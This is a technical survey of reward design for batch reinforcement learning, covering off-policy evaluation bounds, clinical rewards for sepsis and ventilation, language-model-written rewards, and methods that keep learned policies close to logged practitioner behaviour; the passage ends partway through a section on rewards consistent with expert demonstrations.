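# Choosing reward functions for batch reinforcement learning so that learned policies stay close to past behaviour

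## Learning a policy from past records, and why the reward matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Usually the program tries an action, observes what follows and adjusts. In batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, the program has to find a good way of acting using only a fixed set of records of what other people or systems did. This approach suits fields such as medicine, education and finance, where a bad experiment can hurt someone but organisations routinely log current practice.

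A designer still has to write the reward function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The learned behaviour depends on those numbers, and experts find it hard to express everything they know about acceptable practice in them. If the program can experiment, its designer can see the odd behaviour that a careless reward produces and correct the reward. When the program learns from a fixed log, nobody sees the new behaviour until it is put to use, and the log may contain almost no evidence about how well it would work. Researchers are therefore interested in rewards whose best policies stay close to what practitioners already do.

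### From a hospital log to a policy

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, worked with hourly intensive-care records of patients on mechanical ventilators. The *state* at a given hour is the recorded information about the patient, such as heart rate, oxygen saturation, ventilator settings and sedatives. The *action* is the clinicians' choice to have the ventilator on or off for that hour. The next hour's state depends partly on the action and partly on chance. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions for one admission. The standard model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

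A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. Its *value* is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

The discount factor γ sets how quickly rewards and penalties lose weight the further they are in the future. At γ = 0.9, a penalty ten hours away counts about 35% as much as the same penalty now.

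The *behaviour policy*, π_b, is the rule by which the people in the log chose their actions. Usually nobody has written it down, and in a hospital it combines the habits of many clinicians, so the analyst also has to estimate it from the log.

A typical batch learner estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. The estimate is decent when the log has thousands of examples of an action. But suppose clinicians took three very sick patients off the ventilator early and all three happened to do well. The estimate for that choice would then be high, mostly because of luck. Picking the highest estimate favours actions whose value has been overestimated in this way. A program that could experiment would try the action, see ordinary results and lower its estimate, but a batch learner cannot collect new data to correct the error. If an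 action never occurs in the log, its estimate is whatever the fitted function happens to give.

### Rewards as weighted features

In most work on this problem, the reward is a weighted sum, R = w · φ. The vector φ lists *features*, which are measurable facts about a step, such as "the patient has been on the ventilator for more than 48 hours". The *reward weights* w set how much each feature counts. Doubling every weight does not change which actions are best, so Prasad and colleagues fix the scale by making the absolute values of the weights sum to one.

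The linear form has a consequence that Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on. Substitute w · φ into the value and take the constant w outside the expectation:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi_t\right] = w\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\right] = w\cdot\mu^\pi$$

The vector μ holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. It depends on the policy and on how patients respond, but not on w. An analyst who knows a policy's μ can therefore score that policy under any reward with one multiplication. But a new w usually makes a different policy optimal, and the analyst must estimate that policy's μ separately.

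### Three actions and a thousand episodes

An example small enough to work out by hand shows where the trouble starts. The log has 1,000 episodes, all starting in the same state with the same three actions available. Each episode lasts one step, so discounting has no effect.

| Action | Features φ | Share of the log | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 49.5% | 495 |
| B | (0, 1) | 49.5% | 495 |
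| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 1% | 10 |

The designer picks two non-negative weights that sum to one. The reward for action A is the first weight, the reward for B is the second, and the reward for C is 0.6 whatever the weights are. The behaviour policy's feature expectations are (0.501, 0.501), so its value is 0.501 for any weights.

Suppose the designer has no reason to prefer either feature and sets both weights to 0.5. A and B are now worth 0.5 each and C is worth 0.6, about 20% better than past behaviour. The best policy therefore takes C every time, even though the log has only ten episodes of C. The same policy is best whenever both weights lie strictly between 0.4 and 0.6.

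### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how a new policy would perform from data that another policy produced. The basic tool is importance sampling, which counts a logged trajectory more heavily if the new policy would have produced it more often than the behaviour policy did, and less heavily in the opposite case. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, refined the tool by noticing that the weight on a reward need not involve actions taken after it. Prasad and colleagues apply their per-decision estimator to features:

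$$\hat\mu^{(n)} = \sum_{t\ge 0}\phi(s_t)\,\rho_t\,\gamma^t, \qquad \rho_t = \rho_{t-1}\,\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad \rho_{-1}=1$$

Here μ̂⁽ⁿ⁾ is the vector of weighted feature totals for trajectory n, and the estimate μ̂ is the average of these vectors over all N trajectories. The *importance weight* ρ is the product of one ratio for each decision up to step t. Precup and colleagues proved that the estimator is unbiased if the behaviour policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every state.

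If no logged trajectory matches the new policy, importance sampling estimates its return as zero, as Brunskill (2019) pointed out in *Lecture 15* of her reinforcement learning course. This is harmless when returns can't be negative, because the estimate can't be too high. But if every reward is a penalty, zero is the highest possible return, so a policy the log contains no evidence about ranks highest.

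In the three-action problem, "always C" gives each C episode a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and every other episode a weight of 0. The estimated value at equal weights is 10 × 100 × 0.6 / 1,000 = 0.6, which is correct because the log has exactly ten C episodes. If clinicians had chosen C with the same 1% probability but the log happened to contain seven C episodes, the estimate would be 0.42; with thirteen, it would be 0.78.

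The same situation can arise without an action as rare as C, because ordinary disagreements accumulate over longer trajectories. If a new policy always picks one definite action and clinicians pick the same one 80% of the time, only about 1.2% of the logged trajectories agree with the policy throughout 20 decisions, and each of those has a weight of about 87.

The *effective sample size* puts a number on the loss. It is the number of equally weighted trajectories that would carry as much information as the weighted log:

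$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n \rho_n\right)^2}{\sum_n \rho_n^2}$$

For "always C" this gives 1,000² / 100,000 = 10, and for "always A" it gives 495. The formula uses only the importance weights, so it doesn't account for how much the returns vary. Prasad and colleagues treat it as a rough proxy for variance. The effective sample size can be as small with real records as in the toy example. Prasad and colleagues drew trajectories of about 20 steps from a test set of 3,883 admissions, and one of their learned policies had an effective sample size of 8.

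To say how far an estimate might be off, an analyst needs a confidence bound. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved one that uses the variance seen in the sample, where Bernstein's older inequality needs the true variance, which nobody knows. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, considered its use on importance-weighted returns. Let X_n be the weighted return of trajectory n, somewhere between 0 and b, and let V_N be the sample variance. Then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's true value is no lower than

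$$V_{\text{lb}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} X_n \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,V_N \ln(2/\delta)}{N}} \;-\; \frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}$$

The middle term charges for scatter in the data. The last term charges for surprises that could have turned up and didn't, and it shrinks faster as the log grows. (A recent textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), states the inequality in the same form and notes that Gao and Zhou later replaced N − 1 by N in the last term, which changes next to nothing.)

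At 95% confidence and equal weights, the policies in the example come out as follows.

| Policy | Effective sample size | Estimated value | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.495 |
| Always A | 495 | 0.500 | 0.448 |
| Always C | 10 | 0.600 | −0.430 |

The bound for C is uninformative because no policy in this problem can earn less than zero. Each of the two deductions is a little over 0.5.

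In the theorem, the constant b must be at least as large as any individual weighted return, and those reach 100 × 0.6 = 60. Prasad and colleagues instead describe b as the largest achievable value of the policy, which here would be 0.6 and would raise the bound for C to 0.08.

Thomas and colleagues demonstrate this problem on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They had 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but the empirical Bernstein bound depends on the largest possible one, which was about 10^9.4, so the bound came to −129,703. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, gave −5,831,000. They fix this by capping every weighted return at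 a threshold, which they choose using a twentieth of the data. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is still a valid lower bound on the policy's value. With capping, the bound rose to 0.154.

Capping helps when a few extreme weights distort an otherwise informative sample. It does not help with action C, because all ten of its weighted returns are equal. A cap shrinks the average and both deductions in the same proportion, so the bound stays below zero at any threshold.

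### The usual question and its reverse

Most research on safe batch learning takes the reward as given and focuses on which improvements on past behaviour the data can guarantee. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) formalised this question in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The user chooses a baseline, such as the estimated value of past behaviour, and a tolerated error rate δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy worse than the baseline must be at most δ, and the algorithm may return no policy.

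Their method uses a fifth of the trajectories to search for one candidate and keeps the rest for a single test of that candidate's lower bound. They split the data this way because each extra policy tested on the same data adds another chance of a false pass. Testing two policies at δ can raise the error rate to 2δ. When trajectories were few, they found that a plain search tended to choose a policy that was predicted to do exceptionally well and pass easily, but then failed on the held-out data. This is the same lucky-estimate problem, but the held-out test catches it before the policy is used.

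On mountain car, the version that relies on the capped bound alone never changed the policy with 50 trajectories and produced a safe improvement with 900, or with 400 once cross-validation kept the search closer to the initial policy. Looser versions, which rely on approximations from a t-test or a bootstrap, needed less data. In repeated runs, fewer than 0.6% of the mountain car policies that the method declared safe were worse than the baseline, against an allowed 5%, and there were no such errors in the two other test problems. The guarantee holds for only one round at a time. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound for k rounds to kδ, so ten rounds at 5% could carry up to a 50% chance of at least one bad policy. The guarantee also assumes that the future resembles the past, which may not hold for a hospital that changes its protocols.

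Prasad and colleagues ask which rewards permit such guarantees. The example shows why this is a sensible question. At equal weights, the best policy is C, but its lower bound is −0.43, so a cautious analyst would have to keep to past behaviour. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the best policy is A, worth 0.7, and its lower bound of 0.627 is above the 0.501 of past behaviour. The log is the same in both cases, but the change in reward changes which policy needs evaluating.

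The people in the log were mostly competent, so if a reward's best policy departs sharply from what they did, the designer probably left something out. Clinicians may avoid C because of a side effect that neither feature records, or C may be a good idea that few of them have tried. Ten episodes described by two features aren't enough to tell which. Prasad and colleagues therefore accept a reward only if its best policy performs much like past behaviour and can be evaluated with confidence from the log.

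A designer who cares about both features equally doesn't want weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Being able to check a reward against the log doesn't make it the right reward. The designer has to judge how far to move from the reward they want towards one they can check, because the data can't determine that.

### Three senses of "close to past behaviour"

People who want a learned policy to stay close to past behaviour can mean rather different things by it.

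Staying close to past behaviour may mean taking similar *actions*, so that π(a|s) is near π_b(a|s) in each state. Thomas and colleagues impose this directly in their improvement method by searching only among blends απ + (1 − α)π₀ of a new policy and the initial one. With α = 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time must end up between 20% and 70%. Importance weights are ratios of action probabilities, so this kind of closeness determines how well importance sampling can evaluate a policy.

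Or they may mean that the policy leads to similar *states*, with patients spending about as much time on the ventilator, or with abnormal vital signs, as they did before. Feature expectations summarise this, as far as the features capture it. Abbeel and Ng showed what follows if the two vectors lie within ε of each other:

$$|w\cdot\mu^{\pi} - w\cdot\mu^{\pi_b}| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu^{\pi}-\mu^{\pi_b}\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

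This holds for every w whose weights' absolute values sum to at most one, so the two policies perform about equally well under any such reward, even one that nobody has specified. They don't need to take the same actions to do so. In Abbeel and Ng's example of highway driving, replaying an expert's exact path is useless because the traffic is different each time, but a good driver still keeps a safe distance about as often as the expert does.

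In the weakest sense, a new policy is close to the old one if the two policies have similar *value* under one given reward, meaning that w · μ is nearly the same for both at that w. Two policies can have the same value under that reward and almost nothing else in common.

The three measures can rank the same policies in opposite orders. At equal weights, "always A" has a value of 0.500, compared with 0.501 for past behaviour, and it agrees with the logged action in 49.5% of episodes. But its feature expectations, (1, 0), are 0.71 away from the log's (0.501, 0.501), and its value would fall to zero if all the weight moved to the second feature. "Always C" has feature expectations of (0.6, 0.6), only 0.14 away, so it is much closer by this measure, and its value stays within 0.1 of past behaviour's for any choice of weights. However, it differs from 99% of the logged decisions, so the log provides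 little data for testing it.

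## Writing practitioners' knowledge as reward terms or as lists of acceptable actions

A designer can write practitioners' knowledge into a reward by hand. The designer can add terms for the outcomes and warning signs that practitioners watch, and let the learning algorithm find which actions improve them. Alternatively, the designer can list the actions that practitioners would accept in each situation, then adjust an existing reward until its best policy chooses only listed actions.

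### Rewards for treating sepsis

Researchers have tried many hand-written rewards for treating sepsis, which is organ failure caused by infection. In the usual version of the problem, an action is a pair of doses, one of intravenous fluids and one of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Each dose has five levels, so there are 25 actions.

The simplest reward depends only on survival. It is zero at every step except the last, when it is a fixed bonus if the patient lives and an equal penalty if the patient dies. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a well-known version by Komorowski and colleagues, with a reward of +100 if the patient survives to 90 days and −100 otherwise. This reward is hard to misspecify, but a single number for a whole stay makes it difficult to determine which of many decisions led to the outcome. Sparse rewards also make off-policy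 estimates noisier. All survivors count the same, whether they recovered in two days or spent weeks on a ventilator.

To give the learner something sooner, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) added two signs of how the patient is doing. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) adds up points for failing organs, and lactate in the blood rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The reward at each step before the last is

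$$r_t = C_0\,\mathbb{1}\big[\text{SOFA}_{t+1}=\text{SOFA}_t>0\big] + C_1\big(\text{SOFA}_{t+1}-\text{SOFA}_t\big) + C_2\tanh\big(\text{Lactate}_{t+1}-\text{Lactate}_t\big)$$

and the last step earns +15 for survival or −15 for death. The coefficients are small so that these terms don't swamp the final one. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), which reuses this reward, gives them as −0.025, −0.125 and −2.

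With these weights, a one-point rise in SOFA lowers the reward by 0.125, while a one-unit rise in lactate lowers it by 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52, about as much as a twelve-point rise in SOFA. The tanh function also flattens large changes. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 4 units in one step and then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four. The jump subtracts 2.0 and the recovery adds 6.1, so lactate returns to its starting level with a net reward of about 4 points before discounting, more than a quarter of the bonus for survival.

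*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the cardiovascular part of the SOFA score depends on the vasopressor dose. A policy can therefore improve the score by cutting the dose, even if the patient still needs the drug.

*Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids choosing coefficients by using a neural network that predicts the log-odds of death from the patient's current observations. The reward at each step is the decrease in those log-odds since the previous step. The network was trained on patients under clinicians' usual treatment, and *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes that the risk may be different under the new policy.

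A designer can also combine several clinical aims into one weighted reward. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, used a weighted sum of changes in SOFA, blood pressure, lactate and other indicators, and inferred the weights from clinicians' behaviour (covered in a later section). They warn that indicators taken from guidelines reflect the best known practice, which may be far from optimal, and that short-term improvement in them does not necessarily correlate with survival. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) argues more broadly that most intermediate rewards are ad hoc and that researchers don't usually check whether maximising them is a reasonable clinical goal.

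The weighting of short-term signs against final outcomes matters a good deal. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained ventilator policies under six such weightings, then scored each policy under the others. Of the 17,182 policies that had done well in the first evaluation, 44% were suboptimal when the weights changed.

Reward terms are sometimes used to compensate for gaps in the data. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* discusses a simulated sepsis patient built from hospital records. A few treatments appeared only a handful of times in the records and had always ended well, so they guaranteed recovery in the simulator. The proposed remedy was to penalize high doses, which would discourage rare treatments with high doses but not those with low doses.

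### What the sepsis rewards track

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on 25,370 intensive-care stays, using the same learning algorithm and settings for all. One reward was based on NEWS2, an early-warning score that combines vital signs. They learned their own reward from discharge summaries. A language model read each summary and rated the stay from 1 (death after a rapid and possibly avoidable decline) to 5 (survival with good recovery), and they trained a reward function so that better-rated stays would receive a higher total reward. On 150 summaries, the language model's ratings agreed with those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (weighted kappas of 0.91 and 0.92).

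The table gives the rank correlation between the total reward of a stay and what happened to the patient.

| Reward | Death | Days free of organ support | Time until shock resolved | Vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| SOFA and lactate, plus survival | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| NEWS2, plus survival | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.30 |

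The SOFA and lactate terms give the learner more frequent feedback, but on these measures the resulting reward is slightly worse than plain survival at separating easy recoveries from hard ones. The reward from discharge summaries does better on recovery and somewhat worse on death. This makes sense because clinicians write about complications and slow recoveries as well as deaths.

It is less clear whether learning from discharge summaries also produces a better policy. Tan and colleagues measured how far clinicians' doses had been from each policy's recommendations, and whether patients did worse when the distance was larger. They didn't use off-policy evaluation because each policy was trained on a different reward, so the values would not have been comparable. The results for death were similar across all the main policies, but for days free of organ support and for doses, the association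 was strongest with the policy learned from discharge summaries.

Some of that association would appear even if the policy were useless. Patients who deteriorate get larger doses, so clinicians' doses will differ most from a low-dose policy's in the patients who were going to do worst anyway. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how sick patients were at the start, but that doesn't remove the effect of later deterioration. They describe their findings as associations, not as evidence that the policy is optimal.

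None of these rewards depends on how often clinicians take an action, so a treatment that appears only ten times in the log still receives the full reward if the recorded signs improve.

### Shaping leaves the best policy where it was

Intermediate terms can change which policy is best, as the lactate example suggests. *Potential-based shaping* is a way of adding them that can't. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising each state is, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

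$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the optimal policy is the same with and without this term, as Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, recount. Adding up the extra reward over an episode of T steps shows why:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel when the shaping terms are summed over an episode. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the policy does not affect the starting state. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

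In the three-action example, every action ends the episode at once. With equal weights and a starting potential of −1, shaping raises the rewards of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 to 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6, so C is still best. To make the policy prefer A or B, the designer would have to lower the reward for C alone by more than 0.1, which a shaping term can't do.

Shaping can still speed up learning because it rewards progress before the end of the episode. But if an analyst builds a model from the log and solves it exactly, shaping leaves the solution unchanged, including any errors caused by too little data. An approximate learner may reach a different policy after shaping, but the theorem does not guarantee that this policy is closer to accepted practice.

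### Asking a language model to write the reward

In their position paper *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025) argue that reward engineering is the bottleneck for applying reinforcement learning to clinical time series. Healthcare has no built-in score as games do, so someone has to design, validate and interpret the reward. They draw practical guidelines from case studies and call on the field to benchmark reward designs and publish them as research contributions in their own right.

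Xu and colleagues try to automate the work. Their pipeline, medR, first gives a language model summary statistics for each recorded feature, such as how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. The model picks the features that matter for the disease and explains its choices. Xu and colleagues repeat this several times, keep the features that win a majority vote and check them with clinicians. The language model then writes a set of candidate reward functions as computer code, all of the form

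$$R_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)-\lambda\,C(a_t)$$

Here Φ is a health score that combines *survival* and *confidence*. The survival part is higher when the chosen features are near their normal range. The confidence part gives older measurements less weight, since a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence about the patient now. Φ also shrinks as the stay goes on, to discourage needlessly long stays. The *competence* part is the cost C(a), which penalises heavier treatment.

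The first two terms look like shaping terms, but there is no underlying reward for them to shape. Xu and colleagues deliberately leave death out because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. The health terms still cancel over a stay, leaving the discounted final score minus the starting score. If the problem is solved exactly, stabilising a patient early therefore increases the total reward only if it shortens the stay, reduces later treatment or improves the final score. If the health score has shrunk almost to zero by the end, the best policy gives close to the least treatment possible.

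To choose among the candidates, Xu and colleagues compute three correlations across the logged stays:

- Survival fitness is the correlation between a stay's total reward and an outcome score, which combines survival with the share of steps at which SOFA stayed near its value on admission.
- Confidence fitness is the correlation between total reward and the average age of the measurements, with the sign reversed.
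- Competence fitness is the correlation between total reward and treatment efficiency, meaning the improvement in the patient's physiology minus a charge for the dose.

The selection method discards any candidate reward that another beats on all three measures, then chooses the remaining one closest to the ideal on all three. For sepsis, the chosen reward scored 0.68, 0.57 and 0.69. Reward code that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass had higher survival fitness, at 0.73, but its competence fitness was only 0.50.

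They tested the resulting policies on sepsis (7,501 patients), ventilation (2,168) and continuous dialysis (857). The scores below come from weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Past treatment | Survival-only reward | Intermediate signs only | medR with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | −54.5 | −45.3 | −13.1 | −12.4 |
| Ventilation | −56.9 | −31.1 | −25.0 | −19.0 |
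| Dialysis | −87.6 | −35.0 | −39.0 | −34.7 |

Xu and colleagues report these as improvements of 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% over clinicians. The gains over ordinary hand-written rewards are much smaller. The ventilation result is the clearest of the three. For sepsis, the 95% intervals for medR and the intermediate-signs reward overlap, and for dialysis, the medR interval runs from −52.7 to −16.5.

These scores also depend on the reward used for evaluation, which was written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. Clinicians might not agree that it measures good care. Weighted importance sampling is a further weakness here because it is biased when few trajectories carry most of the weight. On sepsis, the medR policy chose the same pair of doses as clinicians in 27.7% of the hours among survivors, barely more than the 27.5% for the intermediate-signs reward. At that rate, fewer than two trajectories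 in a thousand would match the policy's doses for even five hours.

All three selection metrics compare rewards on trajectories that clinicians produced, and none assesses the policy that maximises the reward. This gap matters more for staying close to past behaviour, because a reward could rank every logged stay sensibly and still have a best policy that can't be evaluated from the log. The confidence term doesn't help, because it measures how recent a blood test is, not how often anyone tried the treatment. In these experiments, staying close to the data depended on the learning algorithms, which a later section discusses.

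### Changing a reward until its best policies keep to a list

Practitioners may find it easier to say which actions they would never accept than to put numbers on outcomes. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) start from a list of acceptable actions. They call these actions "admissible", but this report uses "acceptable" because Prasad and colleagues use "admissible reward" to mean something else.

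The designer begins with an original reward R̄, which describes the task, and looks for a new reward R that solves

$$\min_{R}\;\max_{\pi}\;\|\bar R-R\|_2-\lambda\,\rho^{\pi,\bar R}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{OPT}^{\varepsilon}(R)\subseteq\Pi^{\text{acc}},\quad \pi\in\text{OPT}^{\varepsilon}(R)$$

The first term is the size of the change to the reward over all state-action pairs. In the second, ρ is the policy's value under the original reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, and λ sets how much that performance matters. OPT^ε(R) contains every deterministic policy whose score under the new reward is less than ε below the best. All of these must belong to Π^acc, the set of policies that take an acceptable action in every state they visit. The designer takes the maximum over π to plan for the learner choosing the worst of the nearly optimal policies.

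In the three-action example, suppose the weights are equal, ε = 0.05, and the list contains A and B but not C. C is initially 0.1 better than A and must become 0.05 worse, so the gap must change by 0.15. The smallest adjustment raises A by 0.075 and lowers C by 0.075.

| Action | On the list | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| B | Yes | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| C | No | 0.6 | 0.525 |

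The total change is √(0.075² + 0.075²) ≈ 0.106. Raising B instead of A would require the same total change, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The new policy takes A every time, although clinicians took B in half the episodes. A list of acceptable actions rules out some actions but doesn't preserve how often clinicians took each of the others.

No pair of feature weights gives these new rewards. Weights of 0.575 and 0.5 would make C worth 0.645. Banihashem and colleagues can change the reward for each action in each state separately, which gives them more freedom than a designer who uses a weighted sum of a few features.

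### Why the list makes the problem hard

This example is easy because actions don't affect what happens next. For all problems of that kind, Banihashem and colleagues give an exact solution, which raises the reward of the best acceptable action in each state and lowers any other rewards that are too high. When actions do affect later states, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no fast method can solve every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Their proof also rules out fast methods that always stay within a certain factor of the smallest possible change, and that factor grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state–action pairs.

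Making the learner adopt one chosen policy is much easier. Once the policy is fixed, its score is a sum of rewards weighted by how often it visits each state, so requiring it to beat a given alternative by ε is a linear condition on R. Earlier work on *reward poisoning*, in which an attacker alters rewards to make a learner adopt a particular policy, solved a version of this problem efficiently. Banihashem and colleagues extend that work with an approximate method that has a guarantee.

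A list of acceptable actions doesn't specify which acceptable policy to choose. Two acceptable actions in each of 30 states allow over a billion deterministic policies, and the one that can be induced with the smallest change to the reward function may not perform best.

They therefore work with a *surrogate problem* that is easier to search. They choose an acceptable policy and a reward together, and require every near-optimal policy to match the chosen policy in the states it visits. Any solution satisfies the original constraint, and its objective is worse than the true optimum by at most (ε/μ_min)√(|S||A|), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and μ_min is the smallest nonzero visiting frequency of any state under any deterministic policy. The surrogate is still NP-hard, and the bound is loose if some policy visits a state only rarely. With ε = 0.1, a smallest frequency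 of 0.01 and 100 state–action pairs, the bound is 100.

Their search method works on one policy at a time:

1. Start with the acceptable policy that performs best under the original reward, and compute the cost of forcing it.
2. Go through the states it visits, beginning where its action gives up the most long-run value compared with the optimal action.
3. In each state, ban the current action, find the best acceptable policy that remains and compute the cost of forcing that one.
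4. If the new policy has a better combined score for cost and performance, switch to it, keep the ban and start again from step 2. Stop when no state offers an improvement.

The search must end because each switch permanently removes some policies. The policy it returns is never worse than the starting one, but it may miss a better policy that requires changes in several states at once.

Banihashem and colleagues tested it in three small grid worlds. In the first, the acceptable actions keep away from the edge of a cliff. In the second, the list excludes the action leading to the goal with the highest reward, because someone might hijack that action. In the third, the designer wants to keep the learner off the grass. The table shows the surrogate objective (lower is better). The greedy method in the middle column chooses the policy whose worst single action loses the least long-run value.

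| Grid world | Force the best-performing acceptable policy | Greedy method | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Hijacked action | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

On the cliff, the search keeps its starting policy, which takes the longer and safer path. The greedy method produces a policy that moves back and forth between two squares and never reaches the goal. In the hijacked-action world, the search leads the learner to a goal worth 5, although another acceptable goal is worth 10, because the lower-value goal requires a smaller change in the reward. A designer who wants better performance can raise λ and accept a larger change.

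### What the method needs besides a log

Banihashem and colleagues assume that the designer knows the probability of every next state after every action, knows the full original reward, and can list the acceptable actions. They also assume finite sets of states and actions, and a learner that finds a nearly optimal policy for the model it receives.

A hospital log provides none of this directly. The analyst can estimate the transition probabilities, but the estimates will be worst for the actions that clinicians rarely took, which are often the ones in question. The designer was already struggling to write the original reward. The analyst could draw up a rough list from the log, for instance by accepting any action that clinicians took in at least 5% of similar cases, which would exclude C. But someone would have to choose the threshold and decide which cases are similar, and practitioners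 might reject some common actions or accept a rare one.

If the analyst controls the learner, a simpler option is to forbid the unlisted actions. Roggeveen and colleagues did something similar with their ventilator policies, allowing each recommendation to move a setting by only one step. Changing the reward makes more sense when the designer can influence the learner only through its incentives, the situation Banihashem and colleagues study.

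The margin ε protects against a learner that is slightly suboptimal in a known model, but errors from a small sample can exceed that margin. Suppose the log contained thirteen episodes of C instead of ten. With the new rewards, the importance sampling estimate for "always C" would be 13 × 100 × 0.525 / 1,000 = 0.68, compared with about 0.57 for "always A". An analyst who chose the policy with the higher estimate would still pick C.

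## Rewards under which expert demonstrations are nearly optimal

A designer who can't list every acceptable action may still have records of competent people doing the task. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, use such demonstrations to narrow down the reward. They assume that the expert does nearly as well as possible under the true reward, so they rule out any reward under which the expert would be doing badly. Many candidates usually remain, so they look for a policy that does as well as possible under whichever remaining reward is worst for it.

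### The consistent set

Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations. Reward weights w are *consistent* if the expert's value is within ε of the best value that any policy could achieve:

$$\mathcal{P}_R=\{\,w:\; w\cdot\mu_E \;\ge\; w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon \;\text{ for every policy's } \mu\,\}$$

Each policy contributes one condition, w · (μ − μ_E) ≤ ε. The condition is linear in w, so the weights that satisfy it form a half-space. The consistent set is the intersection of these half-spaces. It is therefore convex, so any weighted average of two consistent rewards is also consistent.

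In the three-action example, past behaviour is worth 0.501 for any weights. With ε = 0.2, no policy may be worth more than 0.701. The value of "Always A" equals the first weight, so the first weight can be at most 0.701. "Always B" sets the same limit on the second weight. "Always C" is worth 0.6, which is always within the limit. Since the weights sum to one, the first must lie between 0.299 and 0.701.

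A realistic problem has too many policies to write out a condition for each, so Huang and colleagues use a *separation oracle*, a procedure that checks whether a point lies in a convex set and, if not, returns a plane separating the point from the set. To test weights w′, the oracle calls a planner once to find the best policy under w′, then compares that policy's value with the expert's. If the best policy beats the expert by no more than ε, no other policy can beat the expert by more, so w′ is consistent. If the gap is larger, the condition for that policy gives the separating plane.

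Suppose the designer proposes weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the example. The planner returns "always A", worth 0.9, which is 0.399 better than past behaviour. The oracle rejects the weights and returns the condition that the first weight must be at most 0.701, so one failed test rules out every value above that.

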